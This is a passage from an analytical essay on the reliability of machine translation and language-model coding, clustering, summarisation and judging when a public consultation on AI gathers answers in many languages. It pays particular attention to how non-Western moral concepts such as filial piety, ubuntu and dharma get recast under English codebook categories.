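Authority had the largest gap on both platforms, reaching 0.047 in tweets about All Lives Matter. This matters for "Sit with the elders before you decide" because Skórski's example of the authority foundation is a post that tells people to respect their elders. Skórski attributes the larger gap to real differences in how Polish speakers express authority, rather than to translation errors. But every Polish text in the test was a translation, so the gap more likely reflects something the translation lost or a weakness in how the embeddings represent Polish.

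### How far the Polish result carries

A consultation usually needs translation into English, but Skórski tested translation from English into Polish. Because the posts were written in English, the experiment shows whether Polish can express the distinctions English makes, but not whether English can express those made in Polish or Tamil. In one translation error, Claude translated "sleeping with her" with a coarser Polish verb, whose ending also marks the writer as male. The writer's gender was not specified in the English sentence. Translation into Polish forces the model to add this information, while translation into English can remove it without anyone noticing.

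The classifier test also tolerates translation errors better than a typical pipeline, because Skórski trained a separate classifier on the Polish texts. If Claude had always translated a strong word for loyalty as a weaker one, the Polish classifier could have learned that the weaker word indicates loyalty. A model that sorts statements using a codebook gets no such training and might leave the weaker statements out.

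AUROC can hide this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier scores three statements about loyalty at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two other statements at 0.4 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds all three loyalty statements. If translation makes the statements milder and halves their scores, the loyalty statements get 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30, and the others get 0.20 and 0.10. The loyalty statements still rank above the others, so the AUROC is still 1, but every score is now below the threshold and the classifier finds no loyalty statements.

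Reddit and Twitter posts are short and informal, like consultation answers. But Skórski told Claude to leave hashtags and Reddit abbreviations unchanged, including "NTA", which users write when they think someone is not at fault. Some moral clues therefore reached the Polish classifier in English. A participant's answer about family duty would rarely contain such clues.

The Polish labels came from the English originals. No Polish speakers labelled the translations, and they might have read some posts differently. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) reports a check of this kind on sentence pairs that people had labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Four bilingual annotators relabelled 100 examples in English and 100 in Burmese translation, and matched the original labels 71 percent of the time in English and 63 percent in Burmese. Most of the disagreement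 therefore came from the difficulty of the task, but translation may have added about eight percentage points. An earlier check of French translations found almost no change, so the result for Polish may not apply to more distant languages.

Claude Sonnet also judged the translations, in samples of about 200 posts from each of ten groups, and found no problems in 94.6 percent of them. This is a weak check, as is a model's back-translation of its own work. Skórski had a person validate the scores, and the embedding and classifier tests did not use Claude, so the overall result doesn't depend on Claude's judgments. But high similarity scores may not rule out a change of meaning. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) found that two widely used automatic measures of translation quality were not enough to detect changes of meaning caused by culture.

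Skórski's results are good evidence that broad moral themes can survive translation between two languages with plenty of digital text. They provide much less evidence about whether a coder would understand each person correctly after translation from a low-resource language.

### When a model reads the original badly

Translation can still be the better choice if the model barely understands the participant's language. *BYOL* (2026) tested models on general-knowledge questions in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, and found that accuracy was more than 50 percent lower than in English. If a model does that much worse on factual questions, there is little reason to trust it to interpret a statement about duty in the same language.

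*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) measured how much translation helps, for two languages with far more digital text than Inuktitut. The models had to check claims using the correct evidence:

| | Llama, original | Llama, translated into English | Qwen, original | Qwen, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% | 34.2% | 42.6% |
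| Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Llama scored 80 percent when the material was in English from the start, so translation closed only about half of the gap between its Romanian and English scores. Qwen gained far less from translation, so organisers can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

The effect of translation also depends on what the question is about. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate questions from nine languages into English. Most models answered general questions better in English, but they generally answered questions that required language-specific knowledge better in the original language. A statement such as "AI should not lie" probably resembles the general questions, while a proverb about elders resembles the language-specific ones.

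Much of the evidence for translating first also comes from easier material than a consultation would provide. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that one favourable comparison used only texts originally written in English. Translating these texts back into English returns them to their original language, whereas a participant's Yoruba sentence may never have had an English version.

Organisers also cannot count on one method to work where the other fails. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, tested 14 models and found that translation quality was a good indicator of how well a model did other tasks. For one model, the correlation was around 0.9. A model that translates a language badly will therefore probably also sort untranslated answers in that language badly. A separate translation system may help, but some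 languages will need human readers whichever method the organisers choose.

### Which analyses tolerate translation

Broad topics survive translation best. An early study, *No Longer Lost in Translation* (de Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher, 2018), compared Google's English translations of European Parliament debates in Danish, German, Spanish, French and Polish with professional translations. Word counts from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92. When software divided the debates into 90 topics, the topics' vocabulary and their distribution across documents each correlated at about 0.70 between versions.

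This method discards much of what translation can lose or distort. It ignores word order, and de Vries and colleagues removed very common words before counting, which typically deletes "we" and "not". They recommended machine translation for topic analysis but left its effect on sentiment to later research, because they did not know whether words gained or lost emotional force at random in translation.

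Fine categories survive translation less well than broad ones. *Evaluating Machine Translation Solutions for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* translated tweets from 16 languages into English and back. The similarity between a tweet's topic before and after was 0.98 with two topics to choose from, but 0.81 with 50. Chinese did worst. Sentiment accuracy rose from 65 to 70 percent when the researchers analysed the English versions, but their software relied on lists of positive and negative words, and its English list was longer than the others. The gain may reflect a better English tool, and it doesn't show that translation preserved the sentiment of all the tweets.

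In Pew's results, agreement after Google Translate was adequate for most categories, but it fell to 0.56 for service and civic engagement, compared with 0.73 for the translators who read the originals. For the category of people who had not answered the question, it was 0.45 compared with 0.77. Many translations were just the word "none", which could mean that nothing gave the person's life meaning or that the person had left the question blank. In a consultation about AI, the same confusion could turn "I have no hopes" into a missing answer.

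An organiser can therefore reasonably use translation to find out whether participants talked about jobs, privacy or education, at least in languages that the system translates well. Translations alone are a much riskier basis for judging how strongly people feel, whether they are sincere, whom they include in "we", or whether they see consulting elders as useful advice or as a duty. Comparisons between countries need particular care even on simple topics, because a system may lose more meaning when translating from Greek than from Spanish.

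Fluent English makes these losses hard to spot. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher et al., 2025) reports that readers lose more trust over clumsy wording than over wrong meaning, although wrong meaning can mislead them more. Pew's staff could see at once that the Greek answer was garbled, but a smooth sentence about something else would have given them no warning. Keeping each original beside its translation, as *FAIR* (2025) did for key excerpts in a study of programming contests, at least lets someone who knows the language find the error later.

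## Sorting statements into categories, and the recasting of non-Western moral concepts

A statement can be translated accurately and still lose part of its meaning when a model sorts it. Sorting reduces each statement to the name of a category, and the codebook's writer has already decided which ideas have a category. Recasting a moral concept means restating or coding it in terms of another moral tradition, which replaces part of its meaning. This can happen when a translator renders a single word, as with *lihaz*, or across thousands of statements sorted with the same codebook.

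A model can recast a statement while following its instructions exactly, if the codebook has no category that fits. In an ordinary sorting error, the codebook contains the right category and the model chooses another. A careful human coder with the same codebook would recast the statement under the same label as the model, so comparing the two would show perfect agreement.

### How a category replaces a statement

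Recasting usually begins when the codebook has no category for an idea. Organisers may write the categories before they read any answers, or they may have a model propose topics from English translations, as Dzialets and colleagues did. Either way, the codebook may omit ideas that are common in only a few of the languages.

The model then picks the nearest category, and the category names seem to influence its choice. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that models may ignore a codebook's detailed definitions and rely on the general idea of a concept that they learned in training. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, Zixian He (2026) tested four open models on political event coding, in which a model identifies what one actor did to another. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1.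 Clearer definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average from 0.457 to 0.633. But the models did poorly when the label names were attached to different definitions, which suggests that they relied partly on the names. Reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2 percent of the labels in a set of 312 examples, although the names and definitions stayed the same.

An organiser might try to close a gap by adding a line to a definition, for instance that "financial independence" includes earning money to support one's parents. These results suggest that the added line may have little effect on a model.

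Many prompts also require exactly one label. In the prompt printed in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), for sorting sentences from party manifestos, the model must write the name of the best-fitting label "with no other text". A model following this instruction can't add that two categories fit equally well, or that none does, unless the codebook has a category for that, whereas a human coder could raise the problem with whoever wrote the codebook.

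Once the statement has a label, later steps may count the labels, compare them between regions or pass them to a model that writes a summary. A reader who wonders what "financial independence" means in the results will find only the label's definition, which describes the category, not what any participant said. Readers can learn what the participants meant only by going back to the original statements.

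### One statement through two codebooks

For example, in its interviews with Claude users, Anthropic defined the category "financial independence" as achieving "financial freedom or economic security" through AI, such as through investments, passive income or another escape from economic constraints. About 15 percent of participants in East Asia received this label, the highest share of any region, and about 10 percent did overall. Many of these East Asian participants linked the money to filial piety (duty toward one's parents). One Korean user needed it to care for parents in retirement and to make loved ones happy, not for personal consumption. Anthropic doesn't report how many people made this connection.

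Elsewhere in the same codebook, the definition of "time freedom" includes wanting more time with family and friends. Someone who hopes to give their parents more time and someone who hopes to give them more money therefore go into different categories, and only the time freedom definition mentions family.

Suppose a participant in Korea writes, "I want AI to help me earn enough that my parents can stop working." One codebook has Anthropic's category, and the other adds "duty to family", defined as wanting money, time or skills to care for relatives.

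| | Codebook with "financial independence" only | Codebook that adds "duty to family" |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Financial independence | Duty to family |
| What a reader learns | The participant wants to escape economic constraints | The participant wants to provide for relatives |
| What a summary might say | People hope AI will give them financial freedom | People hope AI will help them look after their families |
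| What a developer might build | A tool for managing personal investments | A tool for planning a parent's retirement and care |

The participant wants to take on a long commitment, and the word "independence" suggests nearly the opposite.

The choice of codebook can also reverse a comparison between regions. Suppose 1,000 people take part in each of two regions. In Region 1, 150 people hope for money, 90 of them for their parents' sake. In Region 2, 100 people hope for money, 20 of them for relatives. Region 1 leads 150 to 100 if all these hopes are coded as financial, but Region 2 leads 80 to 60 if hopes for money to help parents or relatives are coded as family instead. The totals match Anthropic's rounded figures of 15 and 10 percent, but the motives are invented.

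| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First codebook: financial independence | 15% | 10% |
| Second codebook: financial independence | 6% | 8% |
| Second codebook: duty to family | 9% | 2% |

Region 1 looks keener on financial freedom with the first codebook. With the second, it looks less keen and much more concerned with family. The participants said the same things in both cases, and the model made no mistakes.

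If each person can have only one label, the second codebook leaves 90 people in Region 1 who want more income out of the financial category, so an organiser would undercount the participants who are short of money. The label "duty to family" can also recast what people mean. An American father who wants to pay for his daughter's education might call that love, or just a plan, and be surprised to find it counted as a duty.

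### Four concepts and their likely English labels

In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, filial piety (*xiao*) requires more than financial support. Confucius complains that people call a son filial if he provides his parents with food, though people feed their dogs and horses too. He says the difference is reverence. Even "duty to family", as defined above, would therefore miss the reverence that many Confucians consider essential. Filial piety isn't simple obedience either, since Confucius says children should gently object when their parents are wrong. An English codebook might use "respect", which keeps some of the reverence but drops the obligation to particular people, since someone can respect a stranger without owing them care in old age.

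Another passage conflicts with a common English idea of fairness. A duke praises a man who testified that his father had stolen a sheep. Confucius answers that among upright people where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other. In this passage, loyalty to one's father is part of being upright rather than a temptation to do wrong.

Language models appear to expect people to act out of loyalty but seldom treat loyalty as what makes an action right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. When asked whether it is right to report the crime, every model had a median "yes" rate above 90 percent. When asked whether people do report it, the models answered "yes" much less often, the rate fell as the relationship became closer, and the explanations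 often mentioned loyalty. For a burglary by a best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini gave loyalty as a reason people stay silent and justice as a reason they should not. A model that sorted statements the same way might put "A son does not report his father" under favouritism when the participant had stated a moral principle. The experiment didn't include any sorting, though, and its scenarios were assault, fraud and burglary, in which many people of any tradition would put the victim first.

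The word *ubuntu* comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa. A Zulu saying often used to explain it is usually translated as "a person is a person through other persons". Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher who wrote about African thought more generally, argued in 1984 that human beings become persons by meeting their obligations to a community, and that they can fail to become persons. In 2007, Thaddeus Metz drew on ubuntu to formulate the moral principle that an action is right to the extent that it produces harmony and reduces discord. Harmony, in his account, involves both sharing a way of life and caring about each other's good.

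A participant might write, "An AI that helps me get ahead while my neighbours go hungry makes me less of a person." The nearest label could be "community support", which sounds like a request for services or funding. That label would leave out the participant's main claim, that how people treat their neighbours affects what they themselves become.

The Sanskrit word *dharma* comes from a root meaning to hold or support. It can mean duty, law, right conduct or the order of the world, and Buddhists use it for the Buddha's teaching. In Hindu texts, some duties, such as truthfulness, apply to everyone, while others depend on a person's social class and stage of life. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna doesn't want to fight his own relatives, and Krishna tells him that it is better to do one's own dharma imperfectly than someone else's well.

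"Personal values" would be a misleading label for dharma. Krishna does speak of a person's own dharma, but Arjuna has his duty because he is a warrior, whether he likes it or not. Suppose a teacher tells a consultation that AI must not keep teachers from their dharma. An organiser who read only "personal values" might offer teachers a settings page for their preferences, although the teacher had described obligations that come with the job.

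*Gotong royong* is an Indonesian term for sharing work, as when neighbours repair a house or clear an irrigation channel together. "Teamwork" describes the visible activity, but a team can be a temporary group of strangers, while these neighbours will go on living beside each other. They expect help in return, and people who never turn up may lose standing.

The term also has a political history. Sukarno, who became Indonesia's first president, presented gotong royong as the essence of the new state in 1945. In a 1986 article, the anthropologist John Bowen described how the state later used the same ideal to mobilise villagers' labour for its own projects. An Indonesian who mentions gotong royong may therefore be thinking of help between neighbours or of unpaid work demanded by officials. A model that sorted both kinds of statement under "teamwork" would count both as favouring cooperation.

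### An Indonesian test of three chatbots

Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, looked for recasting in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI* appeared in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*, and Barkin described the research for general readers in *The Jakarta Post* in April 2026. Barkin asked the chatbots questions in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility and well-being, and about several hard-to-translate Indonesian terms, including *gotong royong*.

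Whether Barkin used the English word "education" or the Indonesian *pendidikan*, the answers focused on individual development, autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work. They mostly left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian traditions of education have long emphasised.

Dictionaries often translate *malu* as "shame" or "embarrassment", but Barkin, following earlier anthropologists, describes it as an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone may feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but all three treated *malu* as an individual's emotion when a question used the word in a scenario. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

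This resembles the pumpkin example from Veselovsky and colleagues, in which GPT-4o left local knowledge unused. The same problem could affect the sorting of value statements, because participants use words such as malu without asking the model to define them. If someone writes, "I'd feel malu if my son let a machine choose his career," a model might choose the category "emotional wellbeing". The participant may have meant that letting a machine choose would be improper and would reflect on the whole family. An organiser who tested the model beforehand by asking it to define malu would miss this problem, because the model would define the word well.

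Barkin's newspaper article and the announcement from the University of Puget Sound don't give the number of questions, the model versions, the rules for judging the answers or the results for gotong royong. According to the announcement, Barkin began the research soon after ChatGPT's release, so some of the answers may come from models that have long been replaced.

Barkin compares the chatbots' answers with scholarly work on Indonesian traditions and doesn't mention any Indonesians who answered the same questions. Plenty of Indonesian parents today may also think of jobs first when they hear "pendidikan". Barkin's explanation, that models do their core reasoning in English, is more definite than the conflicting evidence about their middle layers allows. The study, by someone who knows Indonesia well, usefully demonstrates that a model can recast a concept it can define. It doesn't show how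 often this happens, and the chatbots were giving explanations and advice, not sorting other people's statements.

### Comparing models with native speakers

A more direct test is to have people label texts in their own language and check whether a model chooses the same labels. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Native speakers chose from the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, each divided into a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal, or marked a tweet as non-moral. Each moral tweet received up to three labels, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of them.

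The two models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, were much better at detecting hate speech than at identifying moral concerns. Averaged over three ways of prompting, their F1 scores for moral concerns were as follows:

| | English | Italian | Persian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Trager and colleagues conclude that the models did worse in underrepresented languages, naming Persian and Portuguese. Their scores support this only when those languages are compared with Italian. Neither model did better in English than in Persian, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better in Portuguese than in English. The models did poorly in every language, so the scores are weak evidence of an English advantage in moral sorting.

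Some of the models' apparent errors may be differences of opinion, because only one person labelled the tweets in each language except Portuguese, which had two. The two Portuguese labellers reached good agreement on every category after discussing their disagreements, so the categories are at least usable. The tweets came from collections for hate speech research and are angrier than most consultation answers. Trager and colleagues give only one overall score per language, so their results can't be used to compare how much trouble the models had with loyalty or authority and how much they had with care.

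*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports agreement separately for each category of moral concern. It used dilemmas from one English-language and one Chinese-language source, with every dilemma in both languages. Two people judging which concerns a dilemma involved agreed at 0.90 for care, 0.66 for authority and 0.64 for proportionality (rewards that match what people contribute), where 1 is full agreement. Five models, including two from China, agreed with one another at 0.72, 0.59 and 0.53 on the same three concerns. Both the people and the models agreed least about equality, loyalty and purity, with the models at 0.50 for loyalty and 0.44 for purity.

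People also find loyalty and purity hard to label, so a model's inconsistency about them may not come from a Western bias. The five models agreed fairly well on authority, which is encouraging for statements about elders. But their agreement doesn't show that they are right, because all five could misread a sentence in the same way.

Because both experiments used categories the researchers had chosen in advance, they can show whether a model finds "authority" where a native speaker does, but not whether "authority" was a good description of what the writer meant. To measure recasting, researchers would have to let native speakers propose their own categories, then count how many statements change meaning when coded with a standard codebook. No published study seems to have done this for a global consultation.

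### Whether recasting wrongs the participants

Some philosophers' work suggests that bad categories can be unjust to the people who answered, as well as misleading to the organiser. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept harassing her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use when Wood applied for unemployment benefit. Asked why she had left, she gave personal reasons, and her claim failed. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. Someone cannot make an important experience understood because her society lacks a shared concept for it, and the concept is missing because people like her had little influence on the society's shared concepts.

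"Personal reasons" was the nearest available category for Wood, much as "financial independence" was for the Korean user. But Wood had no name for what had happened to her, even in private, while someone who supports ageing parents out of filial piety knows what to call it, and it is the organisers' codebook that lacks the concept. The American philosophers Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson extended Fricker's idea to cases like this, where a marginalised group has adequate concepts but more powerful people don't use them. Their version fits recasting better, and under it organisers bear more responsibility, because they could have learned the missing concept by asking.

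Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) makes a broader criticism based on ubuntu, which holds that people are persons through their relationships. Mhlambi argues that developers have built AI on a Western view of the person as essentially a rational individual, and that this view has long been used to exclude people. If ubuntu is right, a consultation may go wrong before it labels any statement, because it treats each participant as a separate owner of preferences to be counted. It would record a claim about what neighbours owe one another as one person's preference for community, and adding "ubuntu" to the codebook would not change that.

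Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that language models favour one point of view while silencing or ignoring other ways to categorise the world, and that this continues a long suppression of Indigenous languages in favour of English and other colonial ones. Together, these works support the argument that the organisers invite people to state their values, then publish different values in their name, and that this happens most often to people whose traditions the codebook's writers didn't know, who also tend to have had the least say in designing the consultation.

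One reply is that every summary recasts what people said. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that 49 percent of people asked for truthfulness but meant different things by it, so one label can hide several meanings even when the concept is familiar. An American whose hopes Anthropic filed under "professional excellence" may not recognise them in that label either. Since nobody could read 80,000 full interviews, this is a good answer to anyone who objects to all loss of meaning, but it does not address the complaint that the losses are unequal. Anthropic's nine categories include separate ones for professional excellence, entrepreneurship and financial independence, but none for what people owe their parents.

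The critics may also exaggerate how foreign these concepts are. People everywhere care for ageing parents, and honouring one's father and mother is a biblical commandment. Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, adapted an English list of moral words for Japanese. Japanese participants described situations that followed or violated each of the five moral foundations, and the adapted list matched their descriptions to the correct foundations. Categories developed in English can therefore work in Japanese. But the researchers chose the five foundations in advance, so the test could not reveal a sixth. The descriptions also matched participants' scores on a separate moral questionnaire only for harm and fairness, not for loyalty, authority or purity.

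Overlap may not be enough when a consultation is meant to find where people disagree. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, point out that speakers of two languages can seem to disagree only because their words for a concept differ in meaning. They describe a conflict between using one universal concept in all languages and following how speakers of each language use their own word. A shared codebook applies the same concepts to every language, which makes countries easy to compare, but some of the differences found with it may only reflect differences in what words mean.

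Members of a culture disagree about its moral concepts, so critics of recasting also have to say which meaning a pipeline should preserve. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought that Menkiti gave the community too large a role and that individuals keep rights and the ability to judge their community's values. In India, B. R. Ambedkar attacked the religious basis of caste duties in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), so a participant from India may see dharma as a moral guide or as an excuse for oppression. A codebook therefore should not apply one definition of ubuntu or dharma to everyone who uses the word. But these disputes don't justify recasting dharma as "personal values", because a pipeline should preserve the meaning the participant had in mind, and even a participant who rejects dharma has not called it that.

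The danger that worries me most in practice would be a pipeline that corrects for recasting by assigning people the tradition of their country.

A model might classify any hope for money as "duty to family" if the statement is labeled as Korean. For example, a Korean woman might write, "I want my own income so that I don't have to depend on my husband's parents." She means "financial independence," and "duty to family" would attribute to her an obligation she hopes to escape.

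## Grouping, summarising and scoring statements in many languages

Organisers can cluster statements by their embeddings instead of using a codebook, then ask a model to describe each cluster. The clusters may reflect the participants' languages rather than their opinions.

### Why statements group by language

Ideally, a multilingual model would give a Hindi sentence and its English translation nearly the same embedding, but in practice some of the numbers also reflect the language. Suppose an embedding had only four numbers, two for the advice in a statement and two for its language:

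| Statement | Family | Own choice | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Decide with your parents", in English | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Follow your own interests", in English | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "Decide with your parents", in Hindi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Follow your own interests", in Hindi | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

To find the cosine similarity of two statements, the software multiplies their matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the product of the lengths of the two arrows that the lists represent, which is 5 for every pair here. The English and Hindi versions of "Decide with your parents" share only the 1 for family, so their similarity is 1/5, or 0.2. The two English statements give different advice but share the 2 for English, so their similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. Software making two clusters would therefore separate the English statements from the Hindi ones. If every 2 in the table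 were 0.5, the two similarities would swap and the software would group the statements by advice.

When clusters follow language, each one contains both opinions. A model might describe both clusters as having mixed views about careers, and the disagreement over whether to decide with parents would disappear from the results. Or, if 60 percent of the Hindi statements favoured deciding with parents, the model might describe the whole Hindi cluster as family-minded.

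Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models*, found that a popular clustering tool, applied to thesis abstracts written in both English and Chinese, split the same subjects by language. It produced separate English and Chinese topics for cells, proteins and genes, and for financial markets. The researchers traced the problem to numbers in the embeddings whose averages differed sharply between the languages. In a collection of news articles, a compression step that many tools apply before clustering made the difference larger.

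Their remedy rearranges the embeddings so that most of the information about language falls into a few numbers, then shrinks those numbers or deletes the one most tied to language. They measured how strongly a topic's main English and Chinese words occur together, on a scale from -1 to 1. The score for the abstracts rose from -0.24 to between 0.17 and 0.18. For the news articles, which averaged only 11 words and so were closer in length to value statements, it rose from 0.02 to about 0.09.

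In a consultation, this remedy could hide real differences of opinion. It shrinks the numbers that differ between languages, and if Hindi speakers mention family more often, the numbers that represent family will differ too. Organisers could reduce this risk by finding the language-related numbers in a parallel set, made up of the same statements in several languages and checked by people. Differences between languages in that set can't come from the participants' opinions.

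Further training of the embedding model can also help. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) studied claims that fact-checkers see repeatedly in different languages. An existing model had split versions of one claim into three clusters, partly because some were in Serbo-Croatian and others in Spanish or English. They trained it further on 28,000 pairs of matching claims so that it would place matching claims closer together and unrelated claims further apart. Most of the training claims were about politics, while the test used 42,400 claims in 64 languages, mainly about COVID-19.

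| Error in the test | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching claims in different clusters | 8,474 | 6,383 | -25% |
| Different claims in the same cluster | 3,495 | 3,258 | -7% |

Not all 8,474 splits were language errors, because some came from differences in wording within a language. But clusters with several languages improved more than clusters with only one, which suggests that the training reduced the effect of language. The languages were still unequal afterwards, with low error rates for English, Spanish and Arabic, among others, and higher rates for languages such as Macedonian, Greek, Hebrew and Persian.

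These texts were factual claims, such as "Covid-19 vaccines contain graphene oxide", and it is fairly easy to decide whether two of them match. Even so, the researchers relied on three language models to label the matching pairs in their largest dataset. It is harder to decide whether "Sit with the elders before you decide" belongs with "Respect your parents", and two people from the same village might disagree. *Claim2Vec* is good evidence that organisers can measure and partly repair clustering across languages, but the 25 percent improvement may not carry over to values.

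### Which views a summary leaves out

A summary has to leave things out even when everyone writes in the same language. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of how models summarise public opinions, and it introduced the DeliberationBank dataset. Three thousand people in the United States gave opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 per question. Five models wrote 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymaking.

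The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which scored summaries by 18 models. Overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of summariser made only a modest difference.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All the models' summaries were worse at representing people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used embeddings to find unusual opinions, and most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

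Part of the gap could appear even in a fair summary, because if most of the space goes to the most common view, someone with a rare view will find less of their own opinion in it. The scores also came from DeliberationJudge, which may detect familiar arguments more easily than unusual ones. There is still good evidence that summaries represent rare opinions less well, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is unjustified.

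None of this work tested summaries across languages, but the same fault could affect a view that is common only in a small language group, because that view is rare in the consultation as a whole. Suppose 30 of 1,000 participants speak Yoruba, and 24 of them write that AI must not settle disputes that a village should settle together. Those 24 are 80 percent of the Yoruba speakers but only 2.4 percent of all participants, so a summary of the most common concerns would probably omit their view.

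Clustering statements by language can keep a shared concern out of a summary. Suppose 60 of 1,000 participants share a concern, 36 of them writing in English and 24 in another language, and the summariser includes only clusters with at least 5 percent of participants. In a single cluster, the 60 people would make up 6 percent and their concern would appear. If the software splits them by language into clusters of 3.6 and 2.4 percent, the summary will omit their concern, even if the model that writes it treats every language equally.

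*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, the study of European Parliament debates, is closer to a multilingual consultation because its texts contain political opinions. Five models summarised 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, once from the original speeches and once from official English translations. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech.

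The researchers expected the official translations to remove any disadvantage for speakers of lower-resource languages, but the disadvantage remained. The translations may have lost some meaning, since the Parliament sometimes translates through a third language. The measurement could also be at fault, because it used multilingual embeddings to compare English text with speeches in other languages, such as Estonian. If the embeddings reflect language as well as meaning, even a perfect summary could score lower. There were also few speeches in the lowest-resource languages. The study is therefore better evidence that something goes wrong for these speakers than that the summarising models cause it.

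Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly reduce the bias related to speaking order. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced that bias, but the language gap mostly remained.

In *GlobeSumm* (2024), an experiment with news articles, GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Vicuna, took most of the content of their summaries from documents in languages such as English and Spanish, and very little from those in Hindi, Greek or Hebrew. Both models are now old, so current summarisers may not favour the same languages as strongly.

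### What a kappa of 0.3 looks like

Organisers can also use a model as a judge, giving it a text and a question and asking for a verdict, a score or a choice between two options. A judge might decide whether a participant supports a proposal, rate how worried they are, or check whether a summary covers what they wrote. Anthropic, for example, used a model to rate each interview from 1 to 7 for sentiment toward AI.

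A good judge should give the same verdict on a statement and on its accurate translation. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five models, five tasks and 25 languages. The models judged the same content in every language, either deciding whether an answer was correct or grading it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu treated each language version as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

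They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their detailed results average somewhat less, at about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Part of the difference between the two formats may come from the measure, since Fleiss' kappa counts grades of 4 and 5 as complete disagreement, just like grades of 1 and 5.

The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (actual agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

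Suppose a model reads 100 statements in English and again in Hindi, and decides each time whether the participant wants AI to help with career choices. If half of its answers in each language are yes, the English and Hindi answers would agree 50 percent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.3 then means that they actually agree 65 percent of the time, because (0.65 - 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.3. The label-flip rate, the share of statements whose category changes when only the language changes, is 35 percent.

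The same kappa can describe a much steadier judge if nearly all its verdicts are yes:

| | Half the verdicts are yes | 97% of the verdicts are yes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | 50% | 94.2% |
| Actual agreement at a kappa of 0.3 | 65% | 95.9% |
| Verdicts that change with the language, per 100 statements | 35 | About 4 |

This matters for Fu and Liu's results because every answer they gave the judges was correct, and some judges accepted nearly all of them. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the answers about reading passages, with a kappa of only 0.14. The formula implies that any two language versions agreed about 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, when it judged summaries, but it accepted only 65.6 percent of them, which implies about 79 percent agreement. Despite its higher kappa, GPT-4o changed its verdict between languages about five times as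 often as GPT-3.5, though on a different task.

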